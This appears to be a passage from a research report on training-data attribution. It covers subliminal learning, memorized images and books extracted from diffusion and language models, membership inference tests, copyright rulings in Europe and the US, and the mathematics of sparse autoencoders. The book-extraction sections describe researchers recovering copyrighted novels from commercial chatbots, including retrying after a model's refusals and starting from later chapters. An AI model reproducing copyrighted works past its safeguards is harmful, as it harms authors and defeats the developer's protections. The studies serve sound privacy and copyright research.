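The other part is that the examples push in a shared direction. Suppose each of 10,000 examples pushes the student 0.05 units in the owl direction, along with a random push of about 1 unit either way. The random pushes largely cancel and add up to about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ units, while the small consistent pushes add up to 500. The dataset as a whole therefore has a large effect, but removing any one example takes away only 0.05 of the 500 units, or one part in 10,000, which no retraining experiment could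 detect. Similarly, a model trained on a large set of face photographs learns what faces look like from what the photographs share, so removing any one of them makes little difference.

Nief and colleagues describe work by Simon Schrodi and colleagues, who found that the trait depends on a small number of tokens where the teacher's preference changed the digit it wrote. When training skipped those tokens, the effect vanished. Nief and colleagues found that generating new numbers from the same teacher changed the strength of the effect far more than retraining with a new random seed did. In real training data, a few examples may therefore matter much more than the rest, as the harmful ones did in Li and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment.

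A search for similar training examples would give the wrong answer for both subliminal learning and Thomas Jones's landscape, for opposite reasons. The landscape looked like the source of a generated picture but had almost no influence on it. In subliminal learning, the student prefers owls because it was trained on numbers that look unrelated to owls.

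## What outsiders can recover from released models

Removing or adding training data requires control over training, which most people with a question about a released model don't have. An author who suspects that a chatbot was trained on her novel may have the option of downloading the model's weights, but more often she can only type prompts and read the answers. She can try to make the model reproduce passages from the novel, or test whether it assigns those passages a suspiciously high probability. If the developer has published the training data, she can also search it for the novel.

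### Near-copies from image generators

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce an item from its training data. The classic study for images is *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. They tested version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, whose 160 million training images are public. For each of the 350,000 training images with the most near-duplicates, they generated 500 pictures from its caption, 175 million in total. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so they looked for captions where at least 10 of the 500 pictures were almost identical, and compared those pictures with the training images. They found 94 near-copies by pixel distance, and 109 after also checking by eye.

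The model copied about one in 3,200 of the training images tested, even though these were chosen as the likeliest candidates. Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, but the search favoured heavily duplicated images from the start.

A model can also memorize an image that occurs only once, if the image is unusual enough. Imagen, a larger model from Google, reproduced 3 of the 500 training images that were least like the rest, each of which occurred only once in its training set. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 such images. Imagen also reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images. Carlini and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to Imagen's larger capacity, longer training and smaller dataset, which fits the theory of when diffusion models start to copy.

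Pixel distance alone is a poor test of copying. In small models trained on CIFAR-10, the outputs closest to a training image were nearly all plain blue skies or green landscapes, which are close to many training images. "Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" therefore compares each output's distance to its nearest training image with its average distance to the 50 nearest training images. By this test, about a million pictures from 16 small models contained copies of 1,280 training images, or 2.5 percent of the dataset.

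### Books from open language models

The standard test for text takes 100 tokens from a training document, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Anyone who has the weights can calculate the probability of that continuation directly, without generating any text:

$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

If the model gives each of the passage's 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, the probability of generating the whole passage is $p = 0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5 percent. It would take about 200 attempts on average to produce it once.

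In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) calculated this probability throughout the text of 200 books for 14 models with downloadable weights. They started a new 100-token window every ten characters and counted a passage as extractable if $p$ was at least 0.1 percent. Many of the models were trained on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from Books3, but it had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the model wrote out the whole book almost word for word.

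The table gives the share of two novels that falls within continuations with a probability of at least 1 percent. Both novels were in the training data of all three models.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Most of the 200 books looked like *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey. The heavily memorized books were often very popular, and models likely memorized them partly because other websites and books quote them so much. For example, the seven largest models had all memorized the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations that appear all over the internet. But duplication can't be the whole explanation, because newer Llama models usually memorized more of a given book than older ones of similar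 size, though all of them had trained on Books3.

The results also depend on how much of the book the prompt contains. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5 percent of *Beloved* when prompted with 50 tokens from the novel, and nearly 80 percent when prompted with 800.

### Books from commercial models

Users of commercial models usually have no access to the weights, and the companies add safeguards against long quotations. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book. In their most successful runs, they recovered 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent (about 3,200 words) from GPT-4.1.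 The longest passage, from Gemini, was 9,070 words.

These figures are the extremes, and most runs recovered 10 percent of a book or less. The team tried 13 books, most of which they chose because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them. Claude reproduced nearly all of four books, two of them still in copyright. As a control, the team also tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and recovered none of it.

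Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, so the percentages do not show which models memorized more. GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter. The team recovered more text when they started from later chapters and retried after refusals, so the model had memorized parts of the book that the main test missed.

### When matching text is evidence of memorization

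*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tested modified versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 books and reported that they could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a copyrighted book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts any five consecutive words that appear anywhere in the book. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The study also pooled 100 outputs for every excerpt, so it searched for matches in about 100 times as much text as the book contains. A phrase like "two cups on the table" needs to appear only once in all that text to count, so a short match can be a coincidence.

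Cooper, a co-author of both book studies described above, adds that the prompts may have given away some of the wording and that the study had no control with unseen books. Cooper accepts as genuine extraction the runs of text that were hundreds of words long. People suing or planning to sue AI companies had asked Cooper about citing the study.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, show how to measure how often a model reproduces text by coincidence. They ran the same test on text from the training data and on similar text that the model could not have seen. OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54 percent of passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data and 1.84 percent of passages from articles outside it. Predictable wording therefore accounted for about 24 percent of the apparent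 extractions.

The comparison also gives a formal test for a single passage. If a researcher scores $N$ comparable passages from outside the training data, the p-value for a suspect passage $s$ is

$$\hat p(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{outside passages that score at least as high as } s\}}{N + 1}.$$

If none of 99 outside passages scores as high as the suspect one, the p-value is 1 in 100. That is the chance that the suspect passage would score highest by luck if it too were absent from the training data. This holds only if the outside passages are comparable to the suspect one and were absent from the training data.

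Models assign such low probabilities to unseen 50-token passages that even a tiny probability can be good evidence of memorization. On books, the thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$. A passage with a probability of $10^{-20}$ would exceed all of them, but a user would need about $10^{20}$ attempts to see it once. Someone with the weights can therefore detect memorized text that no one will ever extract by prompting the model, and failing to extract a passage is only weak evidence that the model has not memorized it.

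### Testing whether a document was in the training data

A model may give a document a slightly higher probability after training on it, even if it can't reproduce any of it. Membership inference uses such traces to judge whether a particular item was in the training set. The obvious test is whether the model finds the document easy to predict, but any good language model finds simple text easy to predict. A better test compares the model $M$ with a similar reference model that did not train on the document $d$:

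$$\text{score}(d) = L_M(d) - L_{\text{ref}}(d),$$

where $L$ is the average log-probability per token.

Many evaluations of tests for whether a document was in a model's training data are misleading because they compare older documents that were in the data with newer ones that weren't. The two groups differ in topic and style, and Das and colleagues showed that programs with no access to the model could sometimes tell them apart better than the published tests did.

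Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided this problem with a randomized experiment. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI. Beforehand, they made 7,814 pairs of documents matched by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. As the reference, they used the institute's own version of the model, which was trained on the same data in the same order except for the insertions.

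In 4,832 of the pairs, the inserted document was new to the model and appeared only once. Its tokens became about 2 percent more probable on average relative to its partner's, and it gained more than its partner in 85 percent of pairs. But the gains varied so much between documents that the test could seldom identify an inserted one. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1 percent of documents from outside the training data, the test caught only 3.8 percent of the documents in it. Without a reference model, no test caught more than 1.6 percent.

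How likely a flagged document is to have been in the training data depends on how many of the tested documents were in it. The table shows the test applied to 100,000 documents.

| Share of documents in the training data | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 8 | 998 | 0.8% |
| 5% | 190 | 950 | 17% |
| 50% | 1,900 | 500 | 79% |

In the top row, only 200 of the 100,000 documents were in the training data, and the test flags 8 of them. At its false-positive rate of 1 percent, it also flags 998 of the other 99,800, so more than 99 percent of its flags are wrong.

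The test can do better in favourable conditions. With a separate threshold for each source, it detected 52 percent of posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, but only 5.5 percent of scientific papers. Repetition in the training data also makes documents easier to detect, as it does with extraction. The test detected 6 percent of papers that appeared once, 14 percent of those that appeared twice, 41 percent of those that appeared four times and 79 percent of those that appeared eight times, though most levels of repetition had only about 100 pairs.

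Collections of documents are far easier to detect than single ones because the random variation averages out. In this experiment, 13 matched pairs and a perfect reference model were enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents. An outsider would not have that reference model, but 14 pairs would be enough with one trained on the same data in a different order. With the public version of the model from before this stage of training, 87 pairs were needed.

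Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with a method that requires more computation. They trained many reference models, with up to a billion parameters, to run one of the strongest known tests of whether a document was in a model's training data. The test worked, but in practical settings it scored a random training document above a random outside document less than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

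### Whether such a test can prove that a developer used a work

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that membership inference tests cannot support a legal accusation, however accurate they become. Convincing proof requires a known false-positive rate, which is how often the test would flag a work if the developer had not used it. Measuring that rate requires either models trained without the work or comparable works known to be absent from the training data. Outsiders can't retrain a large model, and they rarely know exactly what its training data contained.

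In the OLMo experiment, scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted into the training data also became more probable, apparently because the model had trained on similar papers. This gain was 0.042 in log-probability per token, and inclusion in the training data added only another 0.023. With an improvised comparison that lacked matched papers, researchers could therefore have wrongly concluded that the model had trained on the papers that were left out. The team could separate the two effects only because they had chosen which papers to insert by coin flip.

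An author can make a similar random choice before publishing. For example, she could generate 1,000 random strings, pick one at random to hide in her web page and keep the others secret. A model that never trained on the hidden string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it a higher probability than all 999 others. Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend planting such strings, known as canaries, and watermarking data before publication. Neither method helps with works that are already online.

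They also accept extraction as sound proof, since a long, distinctive passage is very unlikely to appear by chance. But extraction may not prove that the developer used a particular copy. Microsoft's Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books, reproduced a few passages that appear in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These included lines Coates quotes from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 had probably learned from other sources.

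### Searching open training data

When a developer publishes a model's training data, outsiders can examine it directly instead of inferring what it contains. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the trillions of tokens in that data for text that matches a model's output.

An index called a suffix array makes a search this large possible. It lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there, so all the occurrences of a phrase are next to one another. A program finds them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search, which takes about 42 steps for 4 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace looks for the longest stretches of the output that occur word for word in the training data, then uses BM25, the keyword method that Sindlinger and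 colleagues compared with influence functions, to rank the documents that contain them.

OLMoTrace searches for exact matches, so small changes to the text can easily defeat it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables and functions. It did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a 100-point measure of how highly each method ranked the true source. Each changed name split the snippet into shorter matching pieces, which many unrelated files also contained.

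A long, unusual match shows that the passage was in the training data and makes memorization likely, but a short or common one may occur in thousands of documents and gives no reason to attribute the output to any of them. Even with a long match, the model might have written the same passage without that document by learning it from other copies. A model may also depend on documents that share no wording with its output, as the student models in subliminal learning did.

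Open data are more useful for showing that a text was absent. Before their experiment, Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo's training data for passages of 40 or more words from their candidate documents, and replaced 156 that overlapped. The search could still have missed paraphrases, but no outsider could run a comparable search for GPT-4.1 or Claude.

### How courts have read the evidence

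In November 2025, two European courts ruled within days of each other on whether a generative model contains copies of its training data. The English High Court found in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the weights of Stable Diffusion contain no copies of Getty's photographs, while the Munich Regional Court found in *GEMA v OpenAI* that OpenAI's models contain copies of song lyrics.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. It argued that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics largely word for word in reply to simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). OpenAI answered that its models learn statistical patterns and that the output depends on what the user types, according to *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025) by SUISA, GEMA's Swiss counterpart. The court was convinced that the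 lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025) reports that the court treated both the memorization and the output as copying. The court also held that Germany's exception for text and data mining covers the preparation of training data but not the training itself. The case is now before a higher court in Munich.

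The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts had different evidence. GEMA had outputs that matched the lyrics, and models tend to memorize song lyrics because they are short and appear on many websites. Getty argued that the model could be an infringing copy because its developers had copied the photographs during training, not that the weights stored them. The English finding therefore doesn't show that image generators never store training images, and it is consistent with the 109 near-copies that Carlini and colleagues extracted from an early version of Stable Diffusion. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, an appeal that Pinsent Masons discusses in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

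Google may also have to answer for copyright infringement in the replies of its Gemini chatbot, in the view of an adviser to the EU's top court, whose opinion Law360 covers in *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

In the United States, the first two decisions held that training a language model can be fair use, a defence against copyright claims. Ahmed and colleagues point out that in both cases the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their works. One of the cases was Kadrey's suit against Meta. In the book-by-book measurements, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost nothing of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* but most of Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, another book in the suit. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues conclude that authors would have difficulty suing as a group over memorization, because the amount memorized varies by book and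 by model.

These measurements cover only copying, though. Meta did train Llama on *Sandman Slim*, and the novel may have affected how the model writes fantasy even though attempts to extract its text failed. Attribution decay suggests that any such effect would be small, but confirming this would require comparing Llama with a model trained without the book, which only Meta could readily do.

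## Mathematical results on what a sparse autoencoder can recover

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can compute its activations in full without the training data, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to infer the features that make up those activations. Mathematicians have worked out some of the conditions under which it can.

The first question is whether a decomposition is identifiable, meaning that the data allow only that one rather than many that fit equally well. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of identifiability in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. Statistical identifiability means that a method gives the same answer every time it is trained, and structural identifiability means that the answer matches the true causes of the data. Researchers can check the first by training twice, but checking the second requires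 knowing the true causes, which nobody knows for a language model.

### Why data may not reveal their causes

Suppose every picture in a dataset shows a dot, and two independent quantities, its size and its brightness, vary from picture to picture. Measure each from its average, in units that give both the standard bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). Their joint probability density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2}{2}\Big).$$

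This depends only on $z_1^2 + z_2^2$, the squared distance from the centre. A scatter plot of the two quantities is a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new quantities:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

$u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and follow the standard bell curve. A program that draws them at random and computes the dot from them produces the same pictures with the same frequencies as one that draws size and brightness, so you can't tell from the pictures which pair is the original. People would pick size and brightness, but only because they already think in those terms.

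Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem is not limited to bell curves. Let $z$ have two or more independent components, so that its density is a product, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, and

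$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

almost everywhere. In other words, changing any one of the original causes changes every one of the new ones.

For causes spread evenly between 0 and 1, one such map converts each value to its place on a bell curve, rotates the pair of values and converts them back. The values 0.5 and 0.84 become 0 and 1 on the bell curve, then 0.71 and 0.71 after a rotation of 45 degrees, and finally 0.76 and 0.76. The new values are again independent and evenly spread, but each mixes both originals. A method that uses only the data must give the same answer whichever set of causes produced them, so its answer is wrong for at least one of the sets.

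The theorem assumes that the causes are independent, that the method has no labels, and that any process might have turned the causes into data. Locatello and colleagues stress that recovery may still be possible in practice if the data have special structure and the method is built to use it. They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

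The theorem doesn't show that SAEs must fail, because an SAE assumes that features add up rather than allowing any process to combine them. If the causes are independent and not Gaussian, and there are at least as many measurements as causes, an older method called independent component analysis can recover them from such sums, up to their order and scale. But an SAE's success depends on the model really adding its features together.

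### What sparsity adds

Suppose two features are independent and each is present in 10 percent of activations. Both are absent 81 percent of the time, one is present 18 percent of the time, and both are present 1 percent of the time. A scatter plot of their strengths is mostly a cross. With one axis per feature, an activation has 0.2 nonzero coordinates on average. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, nearly every nonzero activation needs both coordinates, and the average rises to 0.38. A method that looks for the sparsest description will therefore find the original axes.

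Recovering features gets harder when a model stores more of them than it has dimensions. In the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, two features that are not neighbours can together produce exactly the same activation as the feature between them would alone. The sparsest description of that activation uses only the middle feature, which is wrong when the other two produced it.

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) uses a standard condition that rules out such coincidences. The columns of $A$ are the feature directions, and at most $k$ features are on at a time. If no combination of $2k$ or fewer directions with nonzero weights adds up to zero, each activation $Az$ has only one description $z$ with $k$ or fewer features. To see why, suppose two such descriptions give the same activation, so $Az = Az'$. Then $A(z - z') = 0$, and since $z - z'$ involves at most $2k$ features,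 it has to be zero.

In the pentagon, any three directions can cancel one another, so the guarantee covers only one active feature at a time. In 2,304 dimensions, randomly chosen directions meet the condition for up to 1,152 active features, far more than the 80 to 320 that Korznikov and colleagues allowed in their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. However, the guarantee requires exact data and directions that are already known, and it doesn't provide a practical way to find the description.

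Zhou and Klindt also proved that when a network trained to classify has fewer dimensions than the number of independent quantities its answers depend on, the best possible version of it generally doesn't represent those quantities along straight directions. The SAE's assumption that features add up then fails, regardless of sparsity.

### Features that shrink or vanish

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out an exact solution for a simplified SAE. It uses the same weights to encode and decode, and it has neither an offset nor a sparsity penalty. If $W_p$ is the matrix that turns the true features $x$ into an activation, they find that the SAE can reach its lowest loss with

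$$\text{SAE features} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_p^{\top} W_p\, x\big).$$

Even an SAE that has found every true direction may output the wrong strengths. Suppose three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own dimension, while the other two share a dimension and point in opposite directions. The activation is then (0.5, 0.2), because 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature now ranks second, and the 0.8 feature appears to be absent. The SAE still reconstructs the activation perfectly, so its explained variance would not show the error.

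In another example, three features share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. When their true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the autoencoder estimates them as 0.3, 0 and 0.

Information about the opposed pair is lost before the activation reaches the SAE. Strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 produce the same activation as 0.2 and 0, or 5.0 and 4.8. No method could distinguish these pairs using only this activation, and neither could a later layer of the model that received nothing else. This raises the question of in what sense the model still represents the 1.0 and the 0.8.

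Cui and colleagues proved that the SAE recovers the features in the limit of extreme sparsity, when almost every activation contains at most one feature. If a model has 73,728 features and 160 are on at once, each feature is off 99.8 percent of the time on average, but the activations are still far from that limit because each contains 160 features.

The negative result doesn't settle what real SAEs can recover, because the recovery proofs assume that any two directions are at least 90 degrees apart. In 2,304 dimensions, at most 4,608 directions can satisfy this, twice the number of dimensions, so the analysis doesn't apply to a model with tens of thousands of features. It also doesn't cover the pentagon, whose neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart.

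The exact solution also fails for the triangle when the SAE has a long list of features. With twice as many features as dimensions, an SAE can use a positive and a negative copy of each perpendicular axis and rebuild every activation exactly. The triangle's own directions leave an error in the example above, so they can't have the lowest loss. Rebuilding the activations exactly doesn't help recovery, because without a limit on the number of active features, any rotation of the perpendicular axes works equally well. This is the same ambiguity as in the dots example.

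As a partial remedy, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to dimensions that many features share. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, a version of this made written labels better at predicting when a feature switches on, raising their score by 3.8 percentage points on average. The features were easier to label, but the score can't show whether they were closer to the true ones.

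### A training method that provably finds the features

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, reach the opposite conclusion from different assumptions. They write the activations as $X = HV$, where each row of $V$ is a feature direction and each row of $H$ lists the strengths of the features in one activation. The strengths can't be negative. Their theorem on identifiability needs four further conditions:

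- Each activation contains at most a fixed, small number of features.
- A feature that is present is, on average, reasonably strong.
- The directions of any two features are nearly perpendicular.
- When one feature is present, any other given feature is present much less often than $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the time, where $n$ is the number of features.

Under these conditions, any other list that explains the same activations must contain nearly the same directions, up to order and scale, except that it may split a feature into several finer ones.

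The last condition is the least plausible for language. With 10,000 features, the limit is 1 percent. A feature for dogs is presumably on nearly every time a feature for poodles is, and a feature for English text would be on far more than 1 percent of the time, whatever else was present. In simulations, recovery fell sharply near the limit, so the condition matters for recovery itself as well as for the proof.

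Chen and colleagues then proved that a training method can find the features. Their method adjusts each SAE unit's offset until the unit is active on a chosen share of the data. A unit set to 1 percent tends to learn features that occur about 0.01 to 1 percent of the time. The proof covers a simplified version, in which the true directions are random, the features occur about equally often, the offsets are fixed and the units do not affect one another during training.

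Because the units train independently, several can learn the same feature, so the proof needs an enormous number of them. If $p$ is the share of data on which a unit is active and each activation contains $s$ equally strong features, it requires roughly

$$M \geq n \left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{s}$$

units. For $p = 0.01$ and $s = 3$, that is a million units per feature. In the simulations, where a unit that had learned a feature removed it from the error the other units were trained on, three per feature were enough. The theorem therefore proves that recovery is possible, but it is a poor guide to how large an SAE has to be.

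### What the two sides assume

The two results are compatible because they describe different kinds of model. In the examples of Cui and colleagues, features shrink because they share a dimension with other features that point in the opposite or nearly opposite direction and are active at the same time. Chen and colleagues rule this out in two ways, by requiring feature directions to be nearly perpendicular and by limiting how often two features occur together.

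The number of active features may matter just as much. Suppose 73,728 features have random directions in 2,304 dimensions, and 160 of them are active at strength 1. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.02, so the other 159 active features add a random error of about 0.26 to each reading. If the encoder measures the activation along every direction and keeps the 160 highest readings, about 45 of those will belong to inactive features. With only three active features, the error is 0.03 and mistakes are very rare. A trained encoder can do better than this simple rule, but this rough calculation shows why we can infer little about an SAE with hundreds of active features from a proof for a small, fixed number.

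*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proposes three changes to the SAE. The first is a better encoder, which makes an initial guess at the active features, uses it to correct the readings, and repeats this five times. The second is to allow negative strengths, so that one feature can replace two opposed ones. The third is a penalty that discourages the SAE from using directions that nearly duplicate or cancel one another.

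Their theorem concerns agreement between two trainings and makes no claim about the truth. Its main condition is

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \;\leq\; \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \;\leq\; (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2,$$

where $D$ is the SAE's list of directions and $z$ is any set of strengths on the features active in two observed activations taken together. The smaller $\delta$ is, the closer these directions are to perpendicular. In addition, the features must appear in varied enough combinations, and the SAEs must rebuild nearly every activation with little error. Two SAEs that meet all this will have nearly the same directions and switch on nearly the same features, and the remaining difference goes to zero as the reconstruction error does.

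Repeated trainings can agree on the directions and still disagree about which features are active. Nelson and colleagues proved that, for some lists of directions, different encoders can rebuild the data equally well with different features switched on, much as in the pentagon. Their full method made repeated trainings agree almost perfectly on artificial data, but on Pythia-160M its trainings agreed slightly less than an ordinary SAE's about which features were active.

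### Covering a circle with narrow features

All these results treat a feature as a single direction that is present to some degree. Hours of the day don't fit this well because they form a loop, with 11 p.m. close to both 10 p.m. and midnight. Suppose a model represents them as points on a circle, $x = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$.

An SAE can represent the circle compactly with four features, a positive and a negative one for each axis. At most two are on at a time, and they rebuild every point exactly. But an SAE can also space $n$ features evenly around the circle and switch on only the nearest one. A point at an angle $\varphi$ from that feature gets a strength of $\cos\varphi$ and has a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. Averaged around the circle, the error is

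$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n} \;\approx\; \frac{\pi^2}{3n^2}.$$

| Features around the circle | Degrees between neighbours | Average squared error | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90 | 0.18 | 82% |
| 8 | 45 | 0.050 | 95% |
| 24 | 15 | 0.0057 | 99.4% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.0003 | 99.97% |

Doubling the number of features cuts the error to about a quarter. A researcher who looked through the 24 features would find one for each hour and might label them all correctly. But the list would not show that the features form a circle or that 11 p.m. comes just before midnight.

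The usual sparsity penalty pushes the SAE towards these narrow features. In the compact solution, the strengths add up to $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$, which averages 1.27. With many narrow features, the total is close to 1, so the penalty is about a fifth lower. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with that penalty on points from a circle. (A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent.) The SAEs tiled the circle with narrow features, and their total loss kept falling slightly until they had dozens of features.

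Michaud and colleagues wanted to know whether a few common curves could use up most of an SAE's list. Suppose the $i$-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and using $n$ features on a concept reduces its loss in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of concepts the SAE finds grows in step with the length $N$ of its list. If $\beta$ is smaller, tiling the common concepts more finely often lowers the loss more than finding a rare one, and the number found grows only as

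$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

A circle causes little trouble here, because its reconstruction error falls quickly as features are added. For a surface with $D$ dimensions, the same kind of calculation gives a $\beta$ of about $2/D$. With ten dimensions, $\beta$ is 0.2, and if $\alpha$ is 0.5, an SAE with 100 times as many features finds only about 40 times as many concepts. Michaud and colleagues also simulated an extreme case, in which the most common concept was a manifold with a very small $\beta$ and every other concept needed just one feature. An SAE with 100 million features found 3 million concepts and used the other 97 million features on the manifold.

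Nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real model, so whether this happens in practice is unknown. Some of the paper's evidence suggests it may not. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped tiling and the loss soon levelled off.

### Curves in a real language model

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for such shapes in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. At one layer, days of the week formed a circle, years a helix, and temperatures a curved line. The model seems to use these shapes, because when the team gradually moved an activation from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, the model's answer probabilities also changed smoothly. Researchers at Anthropic found another curve in how a Claude model tracks line length.

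Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a curve if a small, fixed group of features can rebuild all of it. They proved that an SAE will do this if the curve lies in a space of $k$ dimensions, $k$ of the SAE's directions span that space, the error is low, and no two of the SAE's directions overlap by more than $1/(2k-1)$. The proof uses an idealized encoder instead of a trained one. For a circle, $k$ is 2 and the limit is one third, so any two directions must be at least 70 degrees apart. If an SAE tiled the circle with 24 evenly spaced features, neighbours would overlap by 0.97. The theorem's conditions therefore exclude tiling, so it can't show whether an SAE tiles the circle.

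The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama did not capture the curves. Across five designs with several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, rebuilding a curve accurately took more features than the number of dimensions it occupied. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features that responded to the last digit, switching on every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution because many overlapping features share each part of the curve.

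Different SAEs divided up the curves differently but preserved much the same shape. The finding that SAEs trained twice on the same data learn different features may therefore count less against them, since several ways of dividing a curve can be equally valid. Bhalla and colleagues also grouped features by whether they tended to switch on together or exclude one another. This recovered the groups for temperature and colour, and revealed an unexpected one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They consider the method an unreliable stopgap until someone designs an SAE to find curves directly.

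Their paper also contains an impossibility result, which is easy to misapply because it doesn't concern ordinary SAEs. It covers a rarer design that rebuilds each activation as a weighted average of learned landmark points. Suppose activations are sums of a point $m_1$ from one manifold, $M_1$, and a point $m_2$ from another, $M_2$, and the two lie in perpendicular spaces. If the landmarks match the combined data to within $\varepsilon$, every landmark $P$ satisfies

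$$\mathrm{distance}(P, M_1) \;\geq\; \min_{m_2 \in M_2}\lVert m_2 \rVert - \varepsilon.$$

If the manifolds represent days and colours, each landmark must combine one of each, such as "Tuesday and red", so covering 7 days and 12 colours takes 84 landmarks. An ordinary SAE adds its features together, so it can cover them with 19 features, 7 for the days and 12 for the colours.

### What the proofs leave open

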